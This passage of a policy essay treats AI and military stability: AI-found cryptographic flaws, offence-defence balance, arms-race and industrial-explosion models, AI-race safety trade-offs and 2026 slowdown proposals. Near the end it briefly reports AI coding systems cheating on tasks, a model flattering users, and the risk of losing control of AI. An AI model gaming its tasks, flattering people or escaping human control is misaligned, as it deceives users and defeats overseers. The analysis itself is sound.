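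How the flaws were disclosed may matter more to nuclear stability than the flaws themselves. Both companies first told the American government, which then told Britain through classified channels. Other governments could reasonably wonder how long Washington had known and what it had read in the meantime. The companies also warned that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research. A state that made a similar discovery on its own could keep it secret for years, while its rivals went on trusting links that were no longer secure.

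### When deterrence works but leaders doubt it

A country may fear a disarming first strike even when such a strike would fail. Geist and Lohn warned that a system for tracking launchers could be destabilising if others only believed that it worked, and that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already worked. A country that believes it is about to lose its ability to retaliate still has all its weapons and a reason to use them soon, unlike a country that has already lost that ability and has little left to fire.

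The measures states take to restore their ability to retaliate can also create new risks, as Fearon admits. Geist and Lohn described how Russia, worried about its mobile launchers, was again investing in large silo-based missiles, which it would probably have to launch while an attack was still under way. Smuggled bombs would be worse, since the discovery of one in a harbour could easily start a war. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about the fears two sides could arouse in each other during an intense crisis.

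Schelling's result about rational players is only partly reassuring here, because it assumes that both sides know the odds. He then showed that unreliable warning systems can cause fear to build up even if everyone is rational. A country that is more afraid of a surprise attack will act on weaker evidence of one, and so respond to more false alarms. Its rival sees this and starts acting on weaker evidence too.

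Suppose each side's chance of attacking by mistake in a crisis is 1 per cent plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances then settle at 2 per cent. If AI makes each side more afraid of losing its weapons, so that each adds nine-tenths of the other's chance instead of half, both settle at 10 per cent. The risk rises even though neither government has become more hostile and the weapons may be as safe as before. Machines that respond to warnings without waiting for people could raise it further.

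Winter-Levy and Lalwani recommend that governments check their nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit, and that they stop talking about AI as a wonder weapon. Schelling suggested that a rich country might gain by paying to improve its rival's warning system. He compared the two countries to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the same vault. If one partner cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. A rival would hesitate to install American equipment in its nuclear command system, but the post-quantum cryptography standards are public, so Russia and China can study and use them, or design their own. By urging everyone to move to stronger cryptography, the United States may also be helping its rivals feel safer, which would benefit the United States.

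## Offence, defence and how the balance changes as forces grow

Few military improvements are as harmless as stronger encryption, which makes a country's communications safer without endangering anyone else. How much danger an improvement creates for other countries depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of attacking effort. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* compares, for land war, the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces defending it. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to beat $1 million of defences, the defender has a large advantage. Conquest has nearly always been harder than defence, so people who call a period "offence-dominant" usually mean only that attacking was easier than usual.

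An advantage in striking first differs from an advantage in spending because it depends on the forces that both sides already have. Suppose each side parks its bombers in the open, where a surprise attack would destroy them, but could protect each one with a cheap concrete shelter. Defence has the advantage in spending, yet until one side builds the shelters, each would gain by attacking first.

For arms races, the most important measure of the offence-defence balance is how much a country must spend to restore its safety after its rival spends an extra dollar. If each side must spend 50 cents, an extra $100 million on one side leads to $50 million on the other, then $25 million, and so on, with the increases shrinking towards zero and totalling about $200 million. If each must spend $1.20, every increase is larger than the last and spending keeps growing.

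### Jervis's four cases

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis described four cases, based on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether other countries can tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Others cannot tell the two apart | The most dangerous case. Peaceful states have to arm in the same way as aggressors. | Arming still worries others, but it protects a state more than it threatens them. |
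| Others can tell the two apart | Peaceful states can avoid alarming one another, but conquest may be easy. | The safest case. States can protect themselves openly, and an aggressor's weapons give it away. |

Jervis thought that for most of history, defence had the advantage but offensive and defensive postures were hard to tell apart. Europe before 1914 came close to the more dangerous case, in which the postures are hard to tell apart and attack has the advantage, because its leaders believed that attack had a big advantage. In fact, machine guns and trenches favoured defence. Jervis argued that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's.

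AI probably belongs in the top row. A program that finds software flaws is as useful for breaking into systems as for repairing them, and a drone that guards a border can also cross it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware. This would help outsiders tell military AI from civilian AI, but it would not help them make the distinction that Jervis's safer cases require, between defensive and offensive AI.

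The four cases suggest that the more technology favours attack, the worse off everyone is. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* disputes this with a model in which two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. States do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can deter attacks cheaply. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need expensive forces to deter each other and any war is large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller and quicker. That may be true of a border war between conventional armies, but if the loser had nuclear weapons, it could use them and make even a quick war very destructive.

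### Why the size of forces matters

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the balance often depends on how much both sides invest. For example, a wall along a whole border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an army can walk round the shorter wall. So even if the balance is 3 to 1 when the defender spends $1 million, $6 million of attacking forces may not be enough to beat $2 million of defences.

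One of their models concerns software. Suppose a program contains N unknown flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, the attacker can expect to have A × (N − D)/N usable flaws left. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

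| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender repairs | Flaws the attacker can still use |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 |

When both sides search harder for flaws in the defender's systems, the attacker benefits at first, because two sides that each find only a few flaws will seldom find the same ones. Once each side has found more than half the flaws, further searching by both leaves the attacker with fewer to use, because the defender repairs the ones it finds. Outspending the defender also eventually stops helping the attacker. If there are ten flaws and the attacker has found them all, it can use five when the defender has found five, but none when the defender has found all ten.

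The same thing can happen on land. Imagine a border with ten crossing points, each with room for 10,000 soldiers from each side, where an attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly. If each side has 20,000 soldiers, the defender has 2,000 at every point. The attacker can send 10,000 to each of two points, and 12,000 will get through. If each side has 50,000, the defender has 5,000 at every point and nobody gets through.

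Garfinkel and Dafoe see some of this in the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies deceived the Germans into spreading their troops along the coast, then landed at five beaches with so many troops that at least one, Sword, became congested. If both armies had been much larger, the Germans could have defended every likely beach more easily, but the Allies could not have usefully landed many more men.

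Defence catches up only if a defender can hold any point it fully covers and can eventually cover every point. A ship defending itself against missiles probably cannot cover every point, because interceptors sometimes miss and would get in each other's way if the ship fired enough to fill the sky. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of stopping its target. If 20 missiles meet 20 interceptors, about four get through. If 200 meet 200, about 40 get through, and the ship is no better able to survive them, so growth on both sides helps the attacker in this case.

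Military theorists have usually asked how a new weapon changes the balance between forces of a given size. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect growth in the size of forces to become harder to ignore, because software costs very little to copy and some robots may be cheap to make in very large numbers.

### How much a lead is worth

Economists often describe a fight with a contest function. If one side commits resources x and the other y, the first wins with probability x^m / (x^m + y^m). The number m measures decisiveness, or how much it helps to have more resources than the other side. Hirshleifer plotted the function in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) for three values of m, which give these chances of winning.

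| m | With twice the rival's resources | With ten times the rival's resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 76% |
| 1 | 67% | 91% |
| 3 | 89% | 99.9% |

Decisiveness (m) is separate from the offence-defence balance. Equal forces have equal chances of winning whatever m is, and the formula does not depend on who attacks. Counting each defending unit as three, for example, adds a defender's advantage. An attacker with equal forces then has a 25 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, but less than 4 per cent if m is 3. Higher decisiveness therefore increases the effect of an existing advantage, including a defender's.

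The formula also ignores scale, so doubling both forces does not change the odds. Hirshleifer offered an alternative in which the chance of winning depends on the difference between the forces instead of their ratio. He thought it suited conflicts in which the weaker side has refuges and the stronger side has poor information. In one version, a side with 20 units against 10 has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and a side with 200 against 100 has a 98 per cent chance. If that version is closer to the truth, a 2-to-1 lead that gives only a small advantage today could become almost decisive once machines have multiplied both sides' forces by ten.

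The two formulas have different implications for disarmament. If only the ratio matters and neither side has any weapons, whoever buys a single rifle wins everything, so total disarmament cannot last. If the difference matters, one rifle hardly changes the odds, and both sides may be content to stay unarmed.

Hirshleifer later asked, in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), how long rivals can coexist with no ruler above them. Each rival divides its resources between producing things and fighting over them. Hirshleifer concluded that this coexistence lasts only if m is low enough and every side earns enough to support itself.

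The value of m can determine whether a military lead shrinks or grows. Suppose two rivals fight over everything they own each year, split it according to the formula, and spend the same fraction of their shares on next year's forces. One starts with twice the forces of the other. If m is 0.5, the stronger side's lead shrinks from 2:1 to about 1.4:1 after one year and 1.2:1 after two, and the rivals end up roughly equal. If m is 3, the lead grows to 8:1 and then 512:1. In this example, the lead shrinks if m is below 1 and grows if m is above 1. But even rivals with equal forces can fail the other condition. If each has 50 units of resources, spends 30 on fighting and needs 25 to feed its people, both are 5 units short and neither can carry on.

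Rivalry of this kind can break down into what Hirshleifer called amorphy, where nobody holds on to resources, or into a more organised system such as a hierarchy. *Anarchy and its breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 2009) gives the example of fish in the open sea, which do not defend territories because their food keeps moving. For states, an organised system seems much more likely than amorphy, because land, mines and factories stay where they are and a winner can keep them.

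Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, reached the opposite result by treating each side as a group of people instead of a single actor. Members of a group are tempted to leave the fighting to one another, and when the model includes this temptation, rivalry can be stable even if m is well above 1, probably because shirking limits the total amount of fighting. An army of machines would not shirk, so Hirshleifer's original model may describe automated forces better than human ones.

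### Finding and repairing software flaws

When Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote in 2019, people could still consistently find flaws that automated tools missed. AI now lets both attackers and defenders search much harder for flaws, so it matters a great deal whether further searching by both sides favours attack or defence.

Attackers and defenders may still be at the stage where more searching by both sides favours the attacker. Suppose a large system has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 20. On average, the two sides have less than one flaw in common, so the attacker can still use almost all 20 after the defender fixes the flaws it found. If each side found 500, the attacker could use about 250. More searching by both sides would reduce the danger only beyond that point, and the attacker would still have about 90 usable flaws if each side found 900.

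These figures assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar AI, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. In the extreme case, an attacker who made only as much effort as the defender would find no flaw that the defender had missed. Anthropic and OpenAI separately made the same cryptographic discoveries in December 2026, which is a hint that such overlap may occur.

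The model assumes that defenders repair a flaw as soon as they find it, but in this case even Anthropic and OpenAI need months to switch their own systems to newer cryptography. Less wealthy organisations will presumably take longer. If repairs are slow, attackers who find the same flaws as defenders can use them in the meantime. AI may shorten the delay by writing and testing repairs, but somebody still has to install them in systems that are hard to switch off, such as power stations.

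The long run looks better for defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the balance would decisively favour defence if defenders could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new flaws appear. That is harder when machines also write new software at great speed. A rich government could perhaps do it for its most important systems long before the rest of its economy did.

Until then, mutual hacking could make governments more cautious about starting wars. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, points out that a general whose systems may be compromised cannot be confident that any complicated operation will work. If both sides are about equally exposed, this doubt makes war slightly less likely. But a country that could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its rival's would have a large advantage in a conventional war, at least for a time.

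### Drones and the defence of territory

In 2019, when armed drone swarms were still speculative, Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that larger swarms would help attackers at first, by overwhelming the defences of a target such as an aircraft carrier. Defenders might catch up later, because drones, unlike interceptor missiles, can hover, coordinate closely and take on one attacker after another. A defender with enough drones could perhaps fill the air around what it was protecting. They considered this plausible but far from certain.

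Drones have since helped both attackers and defenders. According to Fearon, their early use helped Azerbaijan to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine to hold back Russian advances. Ukraine also used drones offensively in June 2025, smuggling them deep into Russia to attack military airfields.

The difficulty of covering every point may explain part of this. Two armies can watch a front line closely enough to endanger anything that moves across it. Nobody can watch the whole of Russia that closely, so an attacker can look for a place the defender has left unguarded. Cheap drones may therefore favour defence at the front and attack far behind it.

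Fearon guesses that advanced AI will favour the defender on land once more than one state has it. AI would improve surveillance and targeting for both sides, but an attacker has to cross open ground, where it is easier to see and hit. He finds no reason why better targeting should help the attacker suppress the defender's fire more than it helps the defender hit the attacker. More sophisticated mines, which a defender could control remotely, would add to the defender's advantage.

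There are several reasons to doubt Fearon's argument. Better targeting also exposes the defender's guns, supply depots and command posts, some of which are hard to move. An attacker that sends machines across open ground may be willing to lose a great many of them. The argument also assumes that both sides have the technology, but one side may get it first, as Azerbaijan did with drones.

Fearon raises the case of Taiwan. If China had much better targeting first, it could start an invasion by disabling American forces in the western Pacific, which are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. He thinks the United States and its partners could protect their own missiles by moving them onto submarines, bombers and mobile launchers if they had time. The invasion fleet would still have to cross the Taiwan Strait, where better targeting would work against it.

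Fearon is probably right about two well-equipped armies facing each other across a land border. His argument is less reassuring about a surprise attack on a few bases, or about the years when only one side has the new technology. It is also about territory, and a country that is very hard to invade may still be easy to bombard.

### Whether the balance has changed before

One argument for calm is that the offence-defence balance hardly changed during earlier technological revolutions. Between 1400 and 2013, armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft, but annual war deaths varied between roughly 1 and 100 per 100,000 people worldwide, with almost no long-run trend. Computing power has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not overrun the internet. This may be because every attacker also has to defend. Invaders have to hold what they conquer,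 and hackers have to protect their own secrets, so a technology that makes attack easier may not shift power very much.

The war deaths show that no technology in those six centuries pushed the death rate permanently outside the range it had already covered by 1650. This is some evidence against predictions that a new weapon will lead to endless slaughter. But death rates depend on how often governments fight and how many losses they will accept, as well as on how easy it is to attack. The First World War was one of the deadliest on record even though defence had an overwhelming advantage, and an even stronger defence might have prevented it altogether. Death rates can therefore be high or low whether the balance favours attack or defence.

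The chart also misses much of the harm a shift in favour of attackers would do. People build less where they expect others to seize or destroy what they build, and they keep valuable things off networks they cannot protect. An internet on which attackers had the advantage would be smaller and poorer, but its users might not lose a larger share of what they kept there.

The balance has clearly changed in some fields, such as cryptography. During the Second World War, brilliant teams worked to protect or break codes such as Germany's Enigma, and the outcome was uncertain. Decades later, anyone could download encryption that governments apparently could not break directly, which made online commerce possible. The weaknesses found in 2026 suggest that part of this gain for defence was less secure than it seemed.

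A steady average is not very reassuring, because the death rate has at times risen a hundredfold before falling back. Nuclear weapons existed for only the last seventy years or so of the chart, and a war that used most of them could push the death rate far above its earlier range. The chart is also subject to a selection effect, since only a civilisation that had survived its wars could draw it. If AI gave attackers a large advantage for ten years and defenders then caught up, the long-run trend might look the same as before, but a government could start a disastrous war in those ten years.

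## Arms races when machines build the weapons

If each of two rivals answers an extra dollar of the other's military spending with 50 cents of its own, their build-up soon levels off. Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist, built a theory of arms races on this idea. He began the work while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War (Smith, *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, 2020). His model also includes the burden of maintaining large forces and hostility that does not depend on how many weapons the rival has.

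### Richardson's equations

Let x and y be the quantities of arms that two states hold. Richardson assumed that they change at these rates:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The reaction terms k and l measure how strongly each state responds to the other's arms. The restraint terms α and β measure how much the cost of each state's own arms holds it back. The terms g and h represent fixed grievances and are negative if a state is content.

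The race settles only if αβ is greater than kl. Suppose the second state adds one unit of arms and keeps it. The first state builds until the extra burden balances the extra fear, which takes k/α units. The second state then responds with l/β times that amount. Each round therefore multiplies the previous increase by kl/(αβ), and the increases shrink only if this ratio is below 1.

If both restraint terms are 1 and both grievances are 10, each side settles at 20 units of arms when the reaction terms are 0.5, and at 100 units when they are 0.9. When they are 1.1, both sides keep adding arms without limit. A small increase in fear therefore adds many more arms when the reaction terms are already close to 1.

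Grievances affect where a race settles but not whether it does. Even two contented states can race each other. If the reaction terms are 1.1 and both grievances are −10, the balance point is 100 units each. Both sides keep building if they start at 110 but disarm if they start at 90. Richardson concluded that much of what people blame on aggression is defensiveness.

A third state makes an arms race less stable. With restraint of 1 and reaction terms of 0.6, any two states would reach stable arms levels. If three such states each react to both of the others, each has a combined reaction of 1.2, which exceeds its restraint, and the race escalates without limit. This is a concern for the United States, Russia and China.

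Richardson tested the equations on the years before the First World War, treating France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, reproduces his figures. The four countries' combined military budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the bigger the total, the faster it grew. Richardson calculated that a total of about £195 million would have stayed level. Spending above that level roughly doubled each year, from about £4 million in 1909 to 10, 20, 44 and then 94 million. The equations imply that there would have been no race if the four had spent £5 million less in 1909, but four data points are weak support for that conclusion.

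Smith reports, however, that most surveys find limited evidence of any stable relationship of this kind between rivals' military spending. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit Richardson's equations from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern apparently broke down around the time both went nuclear. Rivals' budgets can also rise together because of lobbying at home or fear of a third country. Richardson said he was describing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". His equations forecast poorly, but they help to separate the ways automation could change an arms race.

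### How automation changes each term

Automation would probably weaken restraint on arms buildups. In Richardson's day, more weapons meant higher taxes and fewer workers for civilian industry. Machines that build weapons need hardly any workers, and a country with a fast-growing economy can enlarge its forces without making anybody poorer.

Automated weapons production would probably also strengthen states' reactions to their rivals' buildups. A state that takes ten years to build a warship can do little this year about a rival's new fleet, whereas a state with automated factories might respond within weeks.

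Automation could make an arms race unstable if it changed the four terms by different proportions. All four are rates per year, so multiplying each by ten would only make the race settle or run away ten times sooner. Suppose both reaction terms are 0.8 and both restraint terms are 1. The race settles because the product of the reaction terms, 0.64, is less than the product of the restraint terms, 1. If automation halves the restraint terms, their product drops to 0.25 and the race no longer settles, although neither government has become more fearful.

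The effect on grievances is harder to guess. Richardson counted trade as a form of cooperation that offsets arms, and countries whose machines make nearly everything at home may trade less.

His equations may not suit automated production at all. According to Smith, the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argue that the equations fail under increasing returns, when each addition to a force is worth more than the last. A race could then settle at either a high or a low level, and a treaty might move it from one to the other. The weaker side might also stop competing in the same weapons and turn to something else, such as terrorism.

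### The industrial explosion

In an industrial explosion, robots and AI build more robots, factories and power stations, and use these to build still more. Labour limits growth today because the number of workers rises slowly. If machines did all the work, growth would depend on how quickly equipment could reproduce itself.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. He uses government tables of what each American industry buys from the others, which show how much steel, power and machinery it takes to make another steel mill, power station or machine. A later instalment, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, allows for changes such as building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. Both figures are for the fastest possible growth,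 with the economy devoted to expanding itself.

If a leader is L months ahead of its rival and output doubles every T months, the leader has 2^(L/T) times the rival's output. Wildeford and Delaney estimate that China is about six months behind the United States in AI. A six-month lead would give a much larger advantage in output if output doubled every month than if it doubled every year.

| Time for output to double | Leader's advantage after a six-month head start |
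|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 8 months | 1.7 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

The formula assumes that both sides start with the same amount of industry, grow at the same rate and spend the same share of output on weapons. If the follower instead starts with twice as much industry and output doubles yearly, a leader six months ahead has only 0.7 times its rival's output. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the industrial one. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, while automating research alone might not, which gives some support to the idea that industry matters more.

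The advantage also ends when growth stops. If both countries run into the same limit on land or energy, the follower reaches it L months after the leader and the gap closes. A leader that wanted to exploit a huge advantage would therefore have to act quickly, unless it had used its lead to seize resources that its rival also needed.

There are good reasons to expect slower growth than Binder calculates. *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* acknowledges that most economists predict AI will add a few percentage points to growth at best. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considers nine objections to very fast growth, including regulation and bottlenecks in production. Advanced chips are an obvious bottleneck because few factories can make them, and energy may be another. The American economy also makes a lot of consumer goods and relatively little machinery and metal,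 so it would have to change what it produces before it could approach the maximum growth rate.

Weapons face further delays because somebody has to test a new design, buy it and work out how to fight with it. An armed force that receives twice as many drones each year does not become twice as good at using them. Automation may shorten these steps, but governments could reasonably refuse to let machines approve their own weapons.

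A growth rate close to Binder's estimates would make a six-month lead useful but not overwhelming, particularly against a country with nuclear weapons. A 64-to-1 advantage from that lead would require doubling every month, several times faster than even his higher estimate. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling, which they connect to self-replicating machines and atomically precise manufacturing, but nobody has built an industry of either kind.

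Restraint might still be hard if growth were slower. In an interview for Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder discusses why competition makes it hard for any country to choose low growth. A country might prefer quiet towns and open countryside to robot factories, but within a few years it could fall far behind a rival that built them.

### Racing at the expense of safety

A race to build AI can be dangerous even if it never leads to fighting. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how competition could lead developers to neglect safety. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

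A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. With full enmity (e = 1), a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, full enmity |
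|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity increase the danger, and so, more surprisingly, does knowledge of capabilities. A team that knows it is only just ahead has a strong reason to cut corners on safety, while a team that knows nothing about either side's capability has less to gain from doing so. This counts against Kreps's hope that openness about progress would make a race safer, since openness may reduce the risk of war but also make teams more careless. Teams could avoid this trade-off by letting others check their safety precautions instead of their capabilities, so that no team had to cut corners for fear that a rival was doing the same.

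*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, and losing control of the AI is worth −C to both states, which can be worse than defeat. The risk of losing control is 15 per cent if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of experts, and zero if it paused. Racing is faster, so between two equal states, one that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent.

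There are four possible outcomes, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

- Preemption: both states race, because each fears defeat more than disaster.
- Trust: each would pause if the other did, but would race if it expected the other to race.
- Subversion: the leader pauses, and the state behind races to overtake it.
- Safe Harmony: both pause.

Which world the states are in depends mainly on C. For two equal states, the formulas give the following thresholds, where σ measures how uncertain the result of the race is.

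| | Both may pause if C is above | Both pause whatever the other does if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser keeps some benefits (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Less certain result (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Subversion requires one state to be clearly ahead. Suppose one state would win 88 per cent of the time if both took the same precautions, with the other values as in the table's first row. The leader pauses once C is above about 1.4, even if its rival is racing, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Above that, both pause. A clear lead can therefore make a pause more secure than equality does, if both states fear losing control enough.

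This is a useful reply to the claim that every country must race out of self-interest. A government that thinks losing control could mean human extinction should put C far above 8.9. But the model makes pausing look better than it is, because in it a pause removes all risk and somebody still gets superintelligence at the end. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations somebody always wins, so σ measures how much luck decides the winner. They also admit that the game has only two players, who choose once and agree about the danger.

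Governments' beliefs may matter more than any of this. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. Most of that evidence is from 2023 to 2025 and is about researchers and the public. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has said it intends to dominate AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

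### Evidence of corner-cutting

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Brundage argues that AI companies were already cutting corners in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each stated in a policy that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. In 2023, companies sometimes held back a new model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had days or weeks. Brundage grants that companies had become better at testing, but argues that this can't be the whole explanation, because they should then also have been fixing more known problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and several companies sold coding systems that cheated on their tasks.

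These failures are small, and ordinary commercial competition may explain them without any rivalry between states. But they show that companies under pressure release systems with faults they could have found. Doing the same with a system that ran a military network would be much more dangerous.

Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of a race between the United States and China: either country could lose the race, it could lead to war, and people could lose control of AI. The third risk is new, because no earlier weapon could pursue goals of its own. A race would leave less time for safety research and make it harder for the two countries to work on it together. The least cautious developer could also decide the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of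 them will make that mistake and go ahead.

Some people think the danger is a reason to race harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and spend the time on safety. The model by Armstrong and colleagues partly supports this. When everyone's capability is known and enmity is total, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team, up to a maximum of 1. But the leader needs a large lead and must be willing to use it up. Rendall and colleagues doubt that an American government would do so, or that China would wait while it did. If racing provokes China into racing too, the United States may have no lead left when it needs to slow down.

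### Whether arms races cause wars

After the First World War, many people agreed with the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, that the arms race had made the war inevitable. The peacemakers of 1919 therefore made disarmament an aim of the League of Nations. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* points out that the 1930s seemed to support the opposite conclusion, because Britain, France and the United States had failed to outgun Germany, Japan and Italy.

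Statistical studies have not settled whether arms races cause wars. Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race in connection with only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace reported that disputes between racing states were very likely to end in war, but critics found serious faults in his method. Researchers now mostly agree that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but still disagree about whether they cause wars or are a symptom of the hostility that does. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests that could distinguish a direct link from an indirect or spurious one.

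An automated arms race could be more dangerous than the average past one because it could change the balance of power faster. Between 1909 and 1913, the four countries in Richardson's study raised their military spending by 45 per cent, but France and Russia together outspent Germany and Austria-Hungary by about 1.4 to 1 at both the start and the end. If output doubles every few months, a small difference in timing can produce a large difference in strength, and with it a motive for preventive war. Racing could then lead directly to war, even between states that began with no great quarrel.

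### Whether AI competition is already an arms race

Smith defines an arms race as a lasting rivalry between hostile powers that prompts them to compete in acquiring military capability. Today's competition over AI only partly fits this definition. Rendall and colleagues do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race. The American government has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which a country in an all-out race would be unlikely to do. Rendall and colleagues also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people linked to the United States invented nearly all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Technology companies that want lighter regulation have done much of the lobbying.

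There is evidence on the other side. In 2024 a commission set up by the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. The chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. But Alibaba has commercial reasons to build better AI, so its plan is weak evidence of the Chinese government's aims.

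A better test, in Richardson's terms, is how much each country would slow down if the other did. At present neither would probably slow down very much, because most of the spending comes from companies competing for customers, many of them against rivals in their own country. The reaction terms would therefore be small, but they could grow quickly. If American leaders keep saying that they are in a race they must win, the Chinese government may come to believe them and respond.

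### Why AI is hard to limit by treaty

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control for two reasons. Military and civilian AI look almost the same, so inspectors would have to examine the software closely to tell them apart. AI is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close examination would expose many other secrets. Nuclear inspections avoid the second problem because an inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or car industry.

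A proposed cartel would aim to make military AI recognisable, without trying to limit AI itself. Its members would supply advanced military AI only to countries that marked their systems in the same way. Such distinctions do not have to come from the technology. In the 1960s, long-range missiles and space rockets stood on similar launch pads. By the 1970s, the superpowers had put their missiles in remote underground silos while their space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground, so anyone could tell the two apart.

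Companies might join to get better access to government contracts and avoid exclusion from important markets. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates rules on nuclear exports, also began partly to keep commercial competition fair.

A watermark identifies the systems of states that follow the rules, but a government building a secret weapon would leave it off. Vaynman and Volpe accept that members of a cartel would have reasons to cheat, and say it can work only if no member could keep a secret advantage for long or gain very much from one. Those conditions are plausible while output doubles once a year, since a hidden six-month lead then multiplies a member's output by 1.4. They would fail if output doubled every month. A cartel therefore suits a slow race much better than the fast one people fear most.

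Rendall and colleagues expect that any limit on AI development based on counting chips will eventually become obsolete, because better algorithms will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They have more hope for joint safety research, which could go ahead even if talks on limits failed. Brundage thinks the United States and China could at least agree that each should keep its own systems under human control and protect them from theft, since neither gains if the other fails to do so.

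### The 2026 proposals to slow down

Some of the people building AI now want governments to slow its development. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop ways of controlling the speed of automated AI research. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, though he opposes a general pause. His November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

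David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Established companies often benefit from rules that newcomers find hard to meet. But a compulsory wait would also delay Anthropic's own models, and it would address the problem in models of racing, in which a company that is careful alone risks falling behind.

The objection about China is harder to answer, because an American law would not bind Chinese companies. The United States could end up in the Subversion world, pausing while China caught up. The effect of the pause would depend on how fast output was growing. By the lead formula, giving up 90 days reduces a country's relative strength by a factor of about 1.2 if output doubles yearly and 8 if it doubles monthly. Governments would therefore find it much easier to agree to a wait before an industrial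 explosion than during one.

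## Escalation when machines act faster than people can decide

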